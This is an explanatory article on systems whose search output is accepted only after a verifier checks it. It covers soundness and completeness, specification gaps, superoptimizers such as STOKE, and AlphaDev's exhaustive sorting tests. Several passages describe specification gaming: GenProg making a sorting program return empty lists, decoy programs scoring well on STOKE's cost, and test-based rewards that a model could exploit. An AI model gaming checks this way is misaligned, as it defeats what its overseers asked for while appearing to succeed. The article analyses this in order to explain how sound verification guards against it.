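# Search checked by a verifier: superoptimizers, AlphaDev and AI theorem proving

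## Search, specification and verifier: the basic ideas

Some computer systems search for answers and output only those that pass a check by a second program. The searcher proposes candidates, often millions of them. The verifier, or checker, tests each candidate against a specification, which is a formal condition that the output must meet. The system discards rejected candidates or uses them to guide the search.

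A superoptimizer, such as STOKE, searches for the fastest or shortest code that does the same job as a given piece of code. AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system, searched for faster sorting routines, and AlphaProof, from the same company, searches for mathematical proofs in Lean. Lean is a proof assistant. People and programs write statements and proofs in its formal language, and a machine checks them. The search methods in these systems have little in common, since some make random edits to code and others use large neural networks, but all of the systems check what the search produces.

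A standing worry in the debate about AI risk is that a powerful optimizer will satisfy the letter of its goal but miss the point. These systems optimize very hard, and people cite them as having caused no disaster of that kind. But the case for existential risk that *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) outlines and then disputes is about superhuman systems with goals of their own, so it is not obvious how much reassurance a safe superoptimizer offers.

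### Sound and complete

A verifier can go wrong in two directions. It can accept something bad, or it can reject something good. A verifier is sound if it never accepts an output that violates the specification, and complete if it accepts every output that meets the specification. Written as implications, for every candidate x:

- sound: if the verifier accepts x, then x meets the specification;
- complete: if x meets the specification, then the verifier accepts x.

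One example of a specification is "this list of numbers is in increasing order", with ties allowed. The obvious checker compares each number with the next and rejects the list if the next is ever smaller. This checker is sound, because if no number is smaller than the one just before it, then none is smaller than any earlier number. It is also complete, because a sorted list never has a smaller number after a larger one, so the checker never rejects it.

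If the checker instead gives up after fifty comparisons and rejects any list it has not finished, it still accepts only sorted lists, so it is still sound. But it rejects the numbers from 1 to 100 in order, so it is not complete. Real verifiers behave like this too. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) mentions in passing that Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, may exhaust its budget trying to prove that a list of 100 elements is sorted.

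A different shortcut is to compare only the first number with the last. Every sorted list passes, so this checker is complete, but it is not sound because the unsorted list 1, 9, 3, 10 also passes.

Neither property is worth much alone. A checker that rejects everything is sound, and a checker that accepts everything is complete.

"Sound" and "complete" also change meaning between neighbouring fields, which causes confusion. Anderson, Pezzè and Young define soundness for program analysis as above, so a sound analysis returns "true" only when the program satisfies the formula. Smaragdakis points out that a sound verifier is a complete bug finder, because a verifier that never passes a faulty program flags every faulty program, along with some correct ones. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, applies both words to specifications, calling a specification sound if it does not reject valid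 programs and complete if it rejects incorrect ones. From here on, "sound" and "complete" describe verifiers.

### Why soundness comes first

A check that lets a few bad items through is not good enough under heavy search, though it often is in ordinary life. Suppose a searcher shuffles ten different numbers at random and submits each shuffle. Only one shuffle in 10! = 3,628,800 is in order. The first-against-last checker accepts half of all shuffles, so only about one in 1.8 million of the lists it accepts is sorted. With the checker that compares neighbours, the same searcher has every list rejected for a long while, but the first list accepted is sorted.

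Let g be the fraction of candidates that are good and accepted, and b the fraction that are bad and accepted. The share of bad candidates among those the system releases is then b / (g + b). On a hard problem few candidates are good, so g is tiny and even a very small b can make most of the released candidates bad. A better searcher doesn't fix this, because a searcher rewarded for acceptance will drift towards whichever kind of accepted candidate is easier to find, and that may well be the bad kind. A sound verifier accepts no bad candidates, so b stays zero however much the system searches.

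Incompleteness, by contrast, only shrinks g. Dahiya and Bansal explain this tradeoff in *Black-box equivalence checking across compiler optimizations* for equivalence checkers, verifiers that try to prove that two programs behave alike on every input. No algorithm can settle that question for all pairs of programs, so an equivalence checker cannot be both sound and complete. An incomplete checker can make a superoptimizer miss an improvement, while an unsound one can make it accept wrong code. Their checker, run on the output of four compilers, proved equivalence in 76% of cases at one standard optimization level and 72% at a more aggressive level. A superoptimizer relying on it would miss some good rewrites, which seems acceptable.

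*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) makes the same choice for a system in which AI agents write the code and the proofs. Rejecting a correct answer reduces the system's coverage but not its soundness, and a "not certified" verdict implies nothing about whether the answer is correct.

### Hard to find, easy to check

This approach is practical only when checking a candidate takes less computation than searching for one, and for many problems it takes far less. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the standard example. If someone multiplies two secret 1000-digit primes and publishes the product, recovering the primes is practically impossible because there are astronomically many possibilities. But anyone who receives a proposed pair can multiply them and compare the result with the published product in a split second.

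The searcher can often supply an object to inspect even for a claim that something does not exist, although such claims look harder to check. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, call this object a certificate and illustrate it with graphs, which are points joined by lines. A graph is bipartite if its points can be painted with two colours so that every line joins points of different colours. A program can show that a graph is bipartite by printing the colouring. It can show that a graph with n points is not bipartite by printing one closed loop with an odd number of lines, without checking all 2ⁿ colourings. If the colours alternate around the loop, the last point ends up the same colour as the first, and a line joins them.

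Such a loop is also easy to find, but the user can check it without knowing how the program found it or why every non-bipartite graph contains one. Similarly, a formal proof lets a user check a theorem without knowing how the proof was found.

Soundness applies to every candidate, including those from a random number generator or an adversarial model, so nobody has to trust the searcher. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) builds a security scheme on this property. A computer receives a program from an untrusted source, together with a proof that the program obeys the computer's safety policy, and runs a quick validator on the proof. If someone tampers with the package on the way, validation usually fails, and if it still succeeds, the altered program is also safe. The receiver still has to trust the implementation of the validator and the soundness of the policy.

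The same argument applies to language models. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that when a model writes proofs unsupervised, a reader needs to trust the checker but can ignore the model's reasoning. Philipp's design also assumes that the agents may be wrong or may be gaming their objectives.

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses this asymmetry to predict that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. If this is even roughly right, it matters a great deal exactly what the verifier checks.

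### The empty list

So far the candidate has been a list. Now suppose it is a sorting program, and the specification requires its output to be in increasing order for every input. Comparing a few neighbouring elements is no longer enough, because there are infinitely many inputs, so the verifier needs a proof. Assume it has one and is sound.

If a specification requires only that no two numbers in the output be out of order, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it. The proof is valid even though the program is useless. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain a limit of formal verification, which is that the verifier works from the specification and never receives the request the specification was written to express.

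Something similar happened with GenProg, a repair tool that mutates buggy code and favours the variants that pass more tests. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only whether the output was in order, and GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) includes this among 32 such anecdotes. Tests are weaker than proof, but the program would also have passed a verifier that required proof of the same condition.

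Gaming means scoring well on a check without achieving its purpose. It requires no intent, and GenProg had none. The specification gap is the difference between what the specification requires and what people wanted. Here the gap is easy to close by also requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Exactly one output then satisfies the specification for any input.

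Silva and colleagues call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for each permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. In one of their weak examples, a method should compute how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. The specification requires only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 verifies. This specification was labelled strong in the VeriEquivBench benchmark. Among the benchmark's single-method files, 70.2% of the specifications with that label turned out to be weak.

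Human labels are sometimes wrong too, though less often. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the common elements of two lists that expert reviewers had called strong, even though an empty list satisfies it. This is clearly not an isolated case, but these are small benchmark problems, not deployed systems, and a weak specification isn't always a mistake. Someone who asks for a shortest route, for example, may be happy with any of several.

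### Four claims inside "gaming is impossible"

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, puts the attractive side of formal checking well. It does not matter if a language model hallucinates nonsense, because the proof checker will reject any invalid proof and force the model to try again. As a statement about invalid proofs, that is close to right. People sometimes slide from there to the view that gaming such a system is impossible, and that view runs together four claims:

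1. The checker is sound in theory.
2. The implementation of the checker is correct.
3. The specification expresses what people meant.
4. The specification covers everything that matters.

A mathematical proof can settle whether a checking method is sound in theory. For example, if no item in a list is smaller than the one just before it, then no item is smaller than any earlier item, so comparing neighbours is enough to check that the list is in ascending order.

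A correct checking method can still be implemented incorrectly. If the loop ends one step early, the checker never reaches the last number and accepts 1, 2, 3, 0. McConnell and colleagues point to many incorrect implementations of correct algorithms. In Lean, trust in a proof depends on the kernel, the small core that checks every step of the finished proof. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) warns that a soundness bug in the kernel could lead it to accept a proof of "False", from which any statement follows. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a verifier's acceptance of a result to be trustworthy. It usually includes more than the kernel, and Philipp's system attaches a list of what must still be trusted to each thing it produces.

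Even a flawless checker does not show that the specification expresses what people meant. *ProofStudio* (2026) distinguishes verification, which establishes that a statement follows from its assumptions, from validation, which checks whether the statement captures the intended requirement. Amster and colleagues give an example of a specification that fails validation. It is meant to describe a method that removes the front element of an array, but one wrong index makes it describe removing the last element. The specification still allows exactly one result for each input, so a test for strength in the sense of Silva and colleagues would not catch the error.

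So somebody has to read the specification, but it can be much shorter than the proof. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement and a proof that runs to hundreds of pages. A person can check the statement and leave the proof to Lean. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a workflow in which no human reviews any proof, and review covers only whether the proof passed the checker and whether the statement is the intended one.

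A specification can match its author's intent exactly and still omit requirements the author never thought of. For example, a program that takes a week to sort a list can satisfy a specification that only requires correct sorting. Silva and colleagues describe a more serious case from IronFleet, a verified distributed system written in Dafny. Its specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the original code did so. Other researchers switched off the part that removes duplicate requests, and the broken version still passed verification.

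Whether to call such an omission a misstatement or a gap in coverage is partly a matter of taste, and the empty list fits either description. Checking for a misstatement means comparing the specification with what the user intended, and Lahiri argues that only the user is an authority on that. Even the user is a poor authority on gaps in coverage. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also describes an optical system that evolved to meet its formal specification and outperformed earlier designs by a factor of two, but had one lens over 20 metres thick. Few people would think to rule out such a lens in writing before a search produced one.

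## Superoptimizers: an existing program as the specification

If a program already does the job but is slow, people can use it as the specification for its replacement instead of writing one from scratch. The replacement has to do what the existing program does. Superoptimizers work this way, which avoids the empty-list problem. A replacement that always returns an empty list differs from a working sorting program on every non-empty input, so a sound equivalence checker will reject it.

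An existing program also makes test cases easy to produce, because running it on an input gives the correct output. The condition that a replacement must meet, "the same output on every input", is also exact. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2013), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, define it for machine code, whose inputs and outputs are the contents of memory and of registers, the small storage slots inside a processor. Two pieces of code are equal if, whenever they start with the same inputs, they leave the same values in every live output, meaning every place that later code will read. The replacement may leave anything in the other registers. In Silva and colleagues' terms, this is a strong specification because it allows exactly one result for each input.

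An existing program can also serve as the specification outside superoptimization. Ramos and Engler built a tool that compares two C functions, such as the old and new versions of the same code, or a simple routine and an optimized one. They report that using it often takes less work than writing a single test case, although it checks only a finite number of paths through the functions.

The drawback is that the optimized program inherits any bugs in the reference program. If the old code mishandles some input, equivalent code must mishandle it in the same way. A sound checker can guarantee only that the superoptimizer adds no new errors.

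### Enumerate, then test

*Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) describes a program that takes machine code for the Motorola 68020 processor and looks for the shortest equivalent. It uses a chosen subset of the processor's instructions to generate every one-instruction program, then every two-instruction program, and so on, until it finds one equivalent to the original. Because it has already tried everything shorter, this is the shortest equivalent program those instructions allow.

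One of its results computes the sign of a number x: 1 if x is positive, −1 if x is negative and 0 if x is zero. A C compiler of the time produced nine instructions for this, and Massalin thought clever programmers could do it in six. The superoptimizer found four, with no comparisons or jumps:

1. Add x to itself. This pushes the top bit of x, which is 1 only for negative numbers, into a one-bit flag called the carry.
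2. Take a second register and subtract both its own value and the carry from it. Whatever it held before, it now holds −1 if x is negative and 0 otherwise.
3. Subtract the doubled x and the carry from zero. This leaves the carry at 1 if x was nonzero and at 0 if x was zero.
4. Double the second register and add the carry.

For a negative x, the last step gives −1 − 1 + 1 = −1. For a positive x, it gives 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, and for zero, it gives 0.

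Massalin's first version checked each candidate by working out a Boolean formula for its output and comparing it with the target's formula. It handled about 40 programs a second, enough to search programs of up to three instructions. Massalin then added a quick test before this check, which ran each candidate on sample inputs and compared the results with the target's. For the sign function, the first inputs were −1000, 0 and 456, followed by every number from −1024 to 1024. Most wrong programs fail on the first or second input, so the superoptimizer could test 50,000 programs a second and search programs of up to 12 instructions in several hours.

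Tests like these are complete, because an equivalent program always passes, but they are not sound, because an incorrect program can pass too. Massalin found that programs almost never passed the tests and then failed the Boolean check, so he dropped the Boolean check and read the surviving programs by hand. When he wrote the paper, he had not yet found an incorrect one. That is encouraging, but it relies on a person reading convoluted code correctly.

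*Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers* (Bansal and Aiken, 2006) describes using a superoptimizer to find the rules for a peephole optimizer, the part of a compiler that replaces short instruction sequences with better ones. Experts usually write these rules. Bansal and Aiken's system collected short sequences from compiled programs and then enumerated possible replacements of up to three instructions for the x86 processors in ordinary PCs. It cut the number of candidates from 162.1 billion to 3.11 billion by skipping sequences that differ from another only in the names of registers and constants, and by leaving out instructions that have a better equivalent.

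The system ran each candidate on two random machine states and looked up collected sequences that gave the same results. It then compared each matching pair on 18 test states: one all zeros, one all ones and 16 random. If the two sequences still agreed, the system used a SAT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a Boolean formula. The formula described a machine state on which the two sequences gave different results, so the system accepted the replacement only if the solver showed that no such state existed.

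A number of pairs passed the tests but failed the proof. Many of these failures involved equality comparisons. Two random 32-bit values almost never match, so random tests rarely exercise the code that handles equal values. The tests also missed cases where two memory addresses were the same. Massalin had seen no such errors, perhaps because he used about two thousand inputs and mostly avoided memory.

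The replacement rules made six small array-processing routines 1.7 to 10 times faster than the versions optimized by the GCC compiler. On whole programs from a standard benchmark suite, the gains were only 1–5% and varied from run to run. This difference is to be expected from a system that examines a few instructions at a time.

### STOKE's random search

Enumeration becomes impractical as programs grow, because each extra instruction multiplies the number of candidates. STOKE, which Schkufza and colleagues built, searches at random instead, so it isn't guaranteed to find the best program. It starts from a sequence of instructions, makes a small random edit, keeps or rejects the edit, and repeats the process for millions of steps.

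A cost function guides the search. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016), a follow-up, writes it with adjustable weights. For a target T and a candidate rewrite R,

cost(R) = w₁ · eq(R, T) + w₂ · perf(R)

The term perf estimates running time by adding up the typical delay of each instruction in R. The term eq measures how far R's behavior is from T's. To compute eq, STOKE runs R and T on a set of test inputs, 32 by default, and counts the bits in which their live outputs differ. It adds penalties if R reads memory it should not or triggers an arithmetic error.

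A proof would be a more reliable measure of correctness, but it is far too slow. On its benchmarks, STOKE could attempt fewer than 100 proofs a second but run nearly 500,000 tests. The bit count also distinguishes nearly correct rewrites from badly wrong ones, while a proof attempt gives only a yes or a no. Schkufza and colleagues made the measure more lenient by applying only a small fixed penalty when a correct value appears in the wrong register. Without that change, the search for one of their main results did little better than random sampling.

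Each step makes one of four edits:

- replace an instruction's operation with another that takes the same kinds of arguments;
- replace one argument of an instruction;
- swap two instructions;
- replace a whole instruction with a random one, or with a marker for an empty slot.

STOKE picks the second kind about half the time and each of the others about a sixth of the time. Every program has a fixed length of 50 slots, and the empty ones let it shrink and grow.

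The rule for keeping an edit comes from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for sampling from a complicated probability distribution by taking random steps. If the current rewrite is R and the edited one is R*, STOKE accepts R* with probability

min(1, exp(−β · (cost(R*) − cost(R))))

where β is a constant that STOKE sets to 0.1. (One formula in the paper has a ratio of the two costs in place of the difference, but the surrounding derivation requires the difference.) An edit that lowers the cost always goes through. An edit that raises it by 10 goes through with probability e⁻¹, or about 37%, and one that raises it by 50 with probability e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. Occasionally accepting a worse program keeps the search from getting stuck at a program that no single edit improves. In the long run the search visits programs in proportion to exp(−β · cost), so it spends most time around the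 cheapest ones, though in practice nobody waits that long.

STOKE can also draw the random number for this decision before it runs the tests. It can then calculate the highest cost it would accept and abandon a bad candidate as soon as the running total passes that limit. This nearly tripled the number of edits it could try per second.

An early version of STOKE could turn unoptimized compiler output into code about as good as GCC's best, but it rarely matched expert programmers, who often used a different method. To reach that method by small edits, the search would have to build it alongside the old one, raising the cost function all the way, and then delete the old one. Schkufza and colleagues therefore split the search into two phases. The synthesis phase starts from random instructions and ignores speed, in the hope of finding a new method. The optimization phase starts from correct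 code, either the target or a program found by synthesis, and uses both terms of the cost function, correctness and speed.

### The validator decides what to keep

The test-based term only guides the search, which sometimes finds useless programs that score well on it. In one benchmark, the task is to round a number up to the next power of two. A power of two has a single 1 in binary, so a program that always returns zero is wrong by just one bit per test. STOKE's cost function gives that program a very low cost, though nothing in it helps the search reach a correct one. The synthesis phase failed on this benchmark and on two others where similarly useless programs had low costs.

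This is gaming in the sense used for GenProg, but it does little harm because STOKE does not release a program just for scoring low on the cost function. When a rewrite passes every test, STOKE sends it to a symbolic validator, which tries to prove that it matches the target on all inputs. The always-zero program fails the tests, so it never reaches the validator. The decoy wastes search effort, but the optimization phase, which starts from the target itself, still found code about as fast as the compilers' on all three benchmarks.

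The validator translates both programs into formulas for an SMT solver, software that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, bits or arrays can be satisfied. The formulas represent registers as strings of bits and require both programs to start with the same live inputs. Each instruction adds a condition relating the machine state after it to the state before. The validator then adds the condition that some live output differs, and the solver checks whether all these conditions can hold together. If they can, the solver produces a starting state for which the programs' live outputs differ; otherwise, the programs are equivalent.

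A small example shows why this matters. Suppose the target returns 1 if a signed 64-bit number x is greater than zero, and 0 otherwise. A search for something shorter might come up with

R(x) = (−x) >> 63

which negates x and then moves the top bit of the result down to the bottom. Computers store signed numbers so that the top bit is 1 exactly when the number is negative. If x is positive, −x is negative and R returns 1. If x is zero, −x is zero and R returns 0. If x is negative, −x is positive and R returns 0.

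The last of these claims has one exception. Signed 64-bit numbers run from −2⁶³ to 2⁶³ − 1, so they can't represent +2⁶³, and negating −2⁶³ gives −2⁶³ back. For the input −2⁶³, R returns 1 and the target returns 0, but the two agree on the other 2⁶⁴ − 1 inputs.

If 32 random tests are the only check, the chance that one of them hits the bad input is 32 in 2⁶⁴, or about one in 6 × 10¹⁷. Trying every input at STOKE's rate of 500,000 a second would take more than a million years. The query to the solver is

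is there a 64-bit x such that target(x) ≠ R(x)?

A solver can treat the 64 bits of x as 64 unknowns and write negation as a set of logical relations between them. Each deduction then rules out a huge group of inputs, so the solver does not need to try them one by one. For this query it should return x = −2⁶³ almost immediately.

STOKE turns such a counterexample into a new test. R now fails a test, its cost goes up, and the search moves on. One possible repair is

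R′(x) = (−x AND NOT x) >> 63

where NOT flips every bit of x, and AND keeps a 1 only where both numbers have one. For any negative x, including −2⁶³, NOT x has a top bit of 0, so R′ returns 0. For zero, −x is zero. For a positive x both top bits are 1. No input distinguishes R′ from the target, so the solver would find the query unsatisfiable and the validator would accept R′.

An experienced tester would have tried −2⁶³, since the ends of a range are a well-known source of errors, but nobody can list in advance all the special values that a random search might find. Schkufza and colleagues report that in practice a few failed validations are enough to build a test set that predicts correctness well. Few later candidates then pass the tests but fail the proof, so the slow validator doesn't hold up the search.

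The validator makes two simplifications. It assumes that code refers to the stack, a region of memory for temporary values, only at fixed distances from a known address. It also treats 64-bit multiplication and division as black boxes, assuming only that equal inputs give equal outputs, because its solver could not handle two or more real multiplications. This is safe, since anything that holds for every possible function also holds for multiplication, but it makes the validator less complete. A later version of STOKE adds a few special rules about multiplication, each of which must be true for the validator to stay sound. The formulas that describe x86 instructions must also be correct, because a proof that uses a wrong formula may not hold for the real processor. Bansal and Aiken needed about two weeks to write theirs.

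### Speedups and a replication

The best-known result of Schkufza and colleagues concerns Montgomery multiplication, a step in the arithmetic behind RSA encryption. They gave STOKE an unoptimized compiled version of the OpenSSL library's routine, which was 116 lines long, and STOKE returned 11 instructions. The new code was 16 lines shorter and 1.6 times faster than GCC's output with full optimization, and slightly faster than the experts' handwritten assembly in OpenSSL. GCC's code used four multiplications to compute a large product that STOKE's code computed with a single x86 instruction.

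They believe this is the fastest possible program for the function, but the validator proves only that it is equivalent to the original. STOKE samples programs instead of searching them exhaustively, so it has no guarantee like Massalin's. It also doesn't prove that a rewrite is faster, but at the end it re-ranks the best-scoring candidates by their measured running times.

Another benchmark, p21, takes three values a, b and c and a number x equal to one of them, and returns the value that follows x in the cycle a, b, c, a. The source code does this with a clever combination of bit operations, and both production compilers translated it literally. STOKE reduced 41 unoptimized lines to five, using instructions that copy a value only if a condition holds.

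In the bachelor's thesis *Evaluating STOKE*, Kowalewski (2022) repeated some of these experiments on a laptop and generally found smaller gains. The table gives running times in seconds.

| Benchmark | GCC, full optimization | STOKE | Reported speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| p21, next value in a cycle | 2.52 | 1.23 | 51% |
| p23, counting 1 bits | 0.62 | 0.54 | 10–14% |
| SAXPY, multiplying and adding arrays | 1.30 | 1.28 | −1% to 3% |
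| Doubling the numbers in a linked list | 3.80 | 3.79 | 0–1% |

The four instructions printed for p21 in Kowalewski's thesis are wrong, though the thesis presents the result as a success. The first sets the result register to zero, the second swaps c into it, and the other two change a register that doesn't affect the result, so the program always returns c. That is correct when x equals b, but the program should return b when x equals a, and a when x equals c. Random tests would almost never expose the error, because a random 32-bit x has about a one in two billion chance of matching a or c, and the original program also returns c when x matches none of the three values.

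Kowalewski did notice another failure, in which STOKE's rewrite of a function from a travelling-salesman program passed all its tests but crashed when the program ran. Kowalewski blamed insufficient testing, which is consistent with the software's formal validator being optional. An example on the project page, *STOKE*, guides the search with eight tests, then accepts a result if it also passes 1,016 others. It replaces a loop that counts the 1 bits in a 64-bit number with a single instruction, cutting the program's running time from 1.046 seconds to 0.133. According to the page, if the tests include only small numbers, STOKE sometimes chooses an instruction that counts just the lower 32 bits.

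A strong search produces wrong programs like these when tests are the final check, so they are not evidence against the validator. They show the value of a proof better than the −2⁶³ example above does. Anyone who relies on a superoptimizer's output should find out which check ran.

### Loops

The original STOKE handles only code without loops, because its validator adds one set of conditions per instruction and a loop may run any number of times. Given a program that walks through a linked list and doubles each number, STOKE could improve the code inside the loop but not the loop itself, and the result was slower than GCC's.

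A checker can unroll the loop, writing out its body for one pass, two passes and so on up to some limit. This bounded check shows whether the programs agree only for runs within that limit. To cover every case, the checker needs a proof by induction. It has to find a relationship between the two programs that holds when they first reach their loops, and show that each further pass preserves it. An extension of STOKE called data-driven equivalence checking derives candidate relationships from test runs and then tries to prove them.

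Churchill, Padon and colleagues developed this approach further in *Semantic Program Alignment for Equivalence Checking* (2019). In their example, one function flips every bit in an array of 32-bit numbers, one number at a time. A faster version flips two numbers at a time, after handling the first number separately if the array's length is odd. The passes through the two loops can't be matched one to one, because the first function makes twice as many as the second, or twice as many plus one when the length is odd.

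Their checker runs both functions on test inputs and looks for points where they have got equally far through the array. It then guesses which facts hold at every such point. Here, the guesses include that both functions have the same number of elements left to process and identical memory contents. An SMT solver must then prove that these facts still hold after every matched stretch of code, and that the matching covers every possible run. If the proof succeeds, the checker returns "equivalent". If it fails, the checker tries another guess, and returns "unknown" when it has none left.

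Tests supply only the guesses, so a poor set of tests can keep the checker from finding a proof but cannot make it accept a wrong program. Churchill and colleagues used this method to verify a hand-optimized GNU C Library routine that measures the length of text, and compiler optimizations on 56 benchmarks. A few of these proofs need on the order of 1,000 processor-hours. *Counterexample-Guided Correlation Algorithm for Translation Validation* (Gupta, Rose and Bansal, 2020) addresses the same matching problem, using counterexamples to choose which parts of the two programs to pair.

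Soundness need not slow down the search if the system uses one check to guide the search and another to accept results. Churchill, Sharma and colleagues did this in *Sound Loop Superoptimization for Google Native Client* (2017), for a system that Chrome used to confine untrusted code. A bounded check guided the search towards faster loops, and a fully sound check decided which ones to accept. They applied this method to 13 functions from the standard C library.

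For real programs, the requirement of "the same output on every input" also needs exceptions. C leaves the result of some operations undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, and compilers take advantage of this. Dahiya and Bansal describe a function that sums the positive numbers in an array of 144 elements, keeping the running total in memory. GCC's optimized version keeps the total in a register and writes it to memory once, at the end. If the function read past the end of the array, it might read the memory that holds the total, and the two versions could then give different results. Because C leaves such a run undefined, the compiler may ignore it, and their checker has to ignore it too. Modelling rules of this kind raised the checker's success rates by 15–52%.

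Checkers also use different definitions of equivalence. Dahiya and Bansal's definition ignores endless loops, exceptions and parallel programs. Under the definition Churchill and colleagues used in 2019, a program that crashes on some input is equivalent to one that runs forever on it. Sharma (2015), in *Conditionally correct superoptimization*, looks for rewrites that match the original only under stated conditions on the input, because the fastest code often relies on such conditions. The proof then applies only to callers that meet those conditions.

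So even with a reference program, someone has to decide which inputs and effects count. That is a much narrower task than writing a specification from scratch, and one tool can apply the same decisions to thousands of programs.

### Compilers, cryptography and language models

Souper applies superoptimization to LLVM, a compiler framework that many programming languages share. It works on LLVM's intermediate code, which sits between the source program and machine code, so an improvement it finds can help on many kinds of processor. An SMT solver helps construct replacements and checks that each one is valid. Souper's developers have also used it to find new optimizations for Microsoft's Visual C++ compiler.

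Alive2 checks optimizations but does not search for them. It takes LLVM code from before and after an optimization and uses an SMT solver to check whether the new code is a valid replacement for the old. The replacement is valid if, wherever the old code's behaviour was defined, the new code does only what the old code could have done. Alive2 unrolls loops up to a limit, so it can miss errors that appear only after more iterations. Even so, course notes from the University of Washington (2026) report that it regularly finds bugs in the current version of LLVM's optimizer. Human experts wrote that optimizer and many people test it, so an automatic search checked only by tests is unlikely to be more reliable.

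CryptOpt, published in 2023, makes random changes to assembly code for the arithmetic behind elliptic-curve encryption. It times each version on the actual processor and keeps a change if the code runs no slower. An equivalence checker then compares the final version with the original program. CryptOpt's developers proved this checker correct in the proof assistant Coq, whereas STOKE's users have to trust a large solver. The proof is feasible because the programs are arithmetic without branches or loops, so the checker needs only some of what a general solver can do. On some Intel processors, CryptOpt produced the fastest known code for Curve25519, which protects much web traffic, and for the curve that Bitcoin uses.

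*Learning to superoptimize programs* trains a model to choose which edits STOKE tries, instead of picking them at random, and leaves the acceptance rule unchanged. A bad model would waste time, but with the validator in place it could not get a wrong program accepted.

The same holds for language models, which can propose whole rewrites at once, as long as a sound verifier checks them. LPO, a 2025 system, prompts a language model for optimizations that LLVM misses and checks the suggestions with Alive2. If Alive2 finds an input on which a suggestion fails, LPO passes the counterexample back to the model for another attempt. Apart from Alive2's limit on loops, LPO works like STOKE with a better way of generating candidates.

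SuperCoder, another system from 2025, trains a language model to rewrite assembly programs that are much longer than STOKE's and may contain loops. Equivalence checking is difficult for programs of that size, so SuperCoder relies on tests, and its training rewards the model for programs that pass them and run faster. Kowalewski's version of p21 would earn a high reward in this training unless the tests included a case where x equals a or c.

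## AlphaDev: when testing every case amounts to proof

Google DeepMind trained AlphaDev with a reward much like SuperCoder's, for passing tests and running fast. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) used it to write sorting routines in x86 machine code, with no SMT solver to check the results. A small set of tests covers every possible input to these routines, so testing rules out errors like the one in Kowalewski's p21, which tests can miss in most code.

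The routines sort three, four or five numbers. A library's general sorting function splits a long array into short pieces and calls a small sort on each piece, so programs run these few instructions constantly.

### The assembly game

Mankowitz and colleagues turned the task into a one-player game in which each turn adds one instruction to the end of a program. A position consists of the program so far and the contents of memory and registers after that program has run on a fixed set of inputs. The main instructions are a move, which copies a value; a comparison, which records its result in the processor's flags; and a conditional move, which copies a value only if the last comparison had a particular result.

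After each move, the system runs the program on the test inputs and compares the output with the correctly sorted numbers. The player earns rewards for correctness and speed. The speed reward either penalizes each added instruction or uses the measured running time. In routines without jumps, the processor executes every instruction, so length is a good proxy for running time. Length is a poor proxy in routines that accept inputs of varying length, so AlphaDev also trained on measured times for those.

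A single wrong instruction can ruin a program, so random play would almost never win. AlphaDev chooses its moves as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, does. A neural network takes in the position and outputs a probability for each possible next instruction, along with estimates of the final correctness and running time. Before each move, AlphaDev runs a Monte Carlo tree search:

1. It follows a sequence of possible instructions from the current program. At first it favours the ones that the network rates as probable, and later the ones that have led to good estimates.
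2. It uses the network to estimate how good the resulting position is, and updates its records for the instructions that led there.
3. After many repetitions, it picks the next instruction with a probability proportional to how often the search tried it.

Training then adjusts the network to predict which instructions the search tried most, so the next search starts from better guesses. A few hand-written rules remove pointless or illegal moves, such as making two comparisons in a row or reading a register that holds nothing yet.

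AlphaDev examined at most 12 million programs for any one task. Mankowitz and colleagues compared it with a random search modelled on STOKE's, which used the same correctness tests and examined up to 31 trillion programs. The random search never found a working routine for three, four or five numbers when it started from nothing. It did match AlphaDev's lengths for those sizes, in less time, when it started from a good existing program. AlphaDev was better at finding programs from scratch and at handling routines with branches.

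### Why 13 tests are enough

Three 32-bit numbers can take 2⁹⁶ combinations of values, or about 8 × 10²⁸. AlphaDev's tests for the three-element sort need only 13 of them, one for each way that three numbers can be ordered:

- 6 orderings in which all three numbers differ;
- 6 in which exactly two are equal (three choices of pair, and the third number is either larger or smaller);
- 1 in which all three are equal.

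The number of possible orderings of n items, with ties allowed, is the sum over k from 1 to n of k! times the number of ways to split the items into k groups, where all items in a group have the same value. In their supplement, Mankowitz and colleagues give 75 orderings for four numbers and 541 for five, and say that computing the reward requires running each candidate on all of them.

This proves correctness because a program that sorts one input also sorts any other input with the same ordering pattern. Suppose the program runs on two such inputs, (5, 9, 2) and (40, 700, −3), and that at some point each register and memory slot in use holds the element from the same input position in both runs, for example the second number. A plain move preserves this match. A comparison gives the same result in both runs because the two elements it compares are in the same order in both inputs, so a conditional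 move or a jump that depends on it also does the same thing in both. By induction, the match holds until the program ends, so the program rearranges both inputs in the same way.

A program that passes the 13 tests sorts all 2⁹⁶ inputs, so the tests are a sound verifier as well as a complete one. A program that returns an empty list fails because the tests require the exact sorted output. Mankowitz and colleagues released exhaustive tests with the finished routines, so other people can repeat the check.

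The argument holds only if the program just copies its inputs and compares them with each other, using the same ordering as the specification. The program also must not read values left over from before it started. A program that compares an input with a constant could sort correctly unless the first number is 1,000,003. It would pass the 13 tests with small numbers and still be wrong. Arithmetic on the inputs can cause the same problem. The argument also doesn't cover floating-point inputs that contain the special value "not a number", which is neither less than, equal to nor greater than anything, so these inputs fit none of the 13 patterns.

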